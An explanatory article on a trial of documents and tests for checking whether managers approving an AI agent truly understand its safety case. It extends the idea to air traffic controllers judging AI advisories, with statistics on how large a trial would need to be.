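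The team started from an existing Google DeepMind safety case, but it fit poorly. It covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, and it concerned harms that reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team narrowed the agent's use, added safeguards, and finally limited RobotCorp's decision to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence, leaving the deployment decision for later. Barrett and colleagues consider this the main result, because trying to justify their understanding changed both the system and the decision.

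Writing the personal statements also exposed gaps in the team's knowledge. In one register, a team member admits to not understanding at all how the team had derived its target probability of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it. A conventional safety case could easily have omitted this.

The team assessed understanding through five capabilities (reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise) and devised tests for them, in many cases with a pass criterion. For example, a manager predicts what would follow from six changes that an expert has kept secret, and passes with at least five correct or well-reasoned answers. This criterion is more specific than anything in the AI Act, but six questions are too few to distinguish reliably between people who understand the system well and those who don't. Someone who is right 70% of the time would pass 42% of the time, and someone who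 is right 90% of the time would fail about 11% of the time.

The larger limitation is that nobody took the tests. The company was fictional, the managers were members of the research team, and most of the evidence for the new safeguards did not exist. Barrett and colleagues report that they devised tests for all five capabilities in all four areas, but they list the revision test for the safety argument as not yet developed. The tests would also have people judge a few of their own answers, which is a weak check because people easily overestimate their understanding. The trial shows that a team can write such documents and may learn from doing so, but it is still unknown whether the tests identify people who understand enough.

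### From approvers to operators

Bloomfield and Barrett designed these documents for people who approve a system. An approver has weeks to study one large decision, but the controller makes dozens of small ones in a shift, with about 30 seconds for each, so she can't fill in a register while two aircraft converge. The capabilities could still guide her training and the tests she takes before using the advisory.

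| Capability | RobotCorp test for a manager | Possible test for a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Reconstruct how bad code could lead to harm, with the safety case closed | Work out which missing fact makes an advised turn unsafe |
| Explain | Explain the system without notes, so that the listener can restate its hazards and safeguards | Tell a trainee which information the system doesn't receive |
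| Predict | Predict the effects of changes that an expert has kept secret | Predict the advice for unfamiliar traffic |
| Challenge | Find two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are | Reject unsound advisories planted in busy traffic |
| Revise | Say how the argument must change if a measurement proves unreliable | Replace a bad turn with a safe instruction |

The last three closely match the working definition. Reasoning and explaining are less essential for an operator. An instructor should use the results on those two to guide the operator's training, not to bar her from using the advisory.

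The register could carry over too, if the designers and instructors filled it in beforehand for all controllers. It might list how the system smooths radar data as something controllers needn't understand, but they must understand whether clearances given by voice reach the system. The register would also help designers decide what to put in the message and what to leave for the manual. They would have to review it after every change to the system, since something controllers didn't need to understand in one version may matter in the next.

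An approver can defer to an engineer's judgement if there are good grounds for trusting it. The controller also has to rely on engineers for things she can't check, such as the accuracy of the forecast. But she can't defer to the system on whether this turn is sound, because checking that is her job. An approver's understanding, however good, doesn't help her at that moment unless it has led to a better display or better training.

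The safety case can connect the two roles in another way. If its authors count on the controller to stop unsound advice, they are making a claim about her, and assessors can demand evidence for it. Suppose again that one advisory in 200 is unsound. Without any evidence about controllers, a cautious assessor should assume that they would follow all of these. By the same calculation as for the proposed trial of the advisory, controllers who reject every planted error would support these claims with 95% confidence, if the trial resembles real work:

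| Unsound advisories judged, none accepted | Share that controllers catch, at least | Unsound advisories followed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0% | 1 in 200 |
| 15 | 82% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 59 | 95% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 299 | 99% | 1 in 20,000 |

A trial of the usual size for medical devices would therefore justify only modest reliance on the controller. A manufacturer that needed a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have to run a much larger trial, make the advice itself more reliable, or add an independent check, such as a program that tests each turn against the latest radar tracks.
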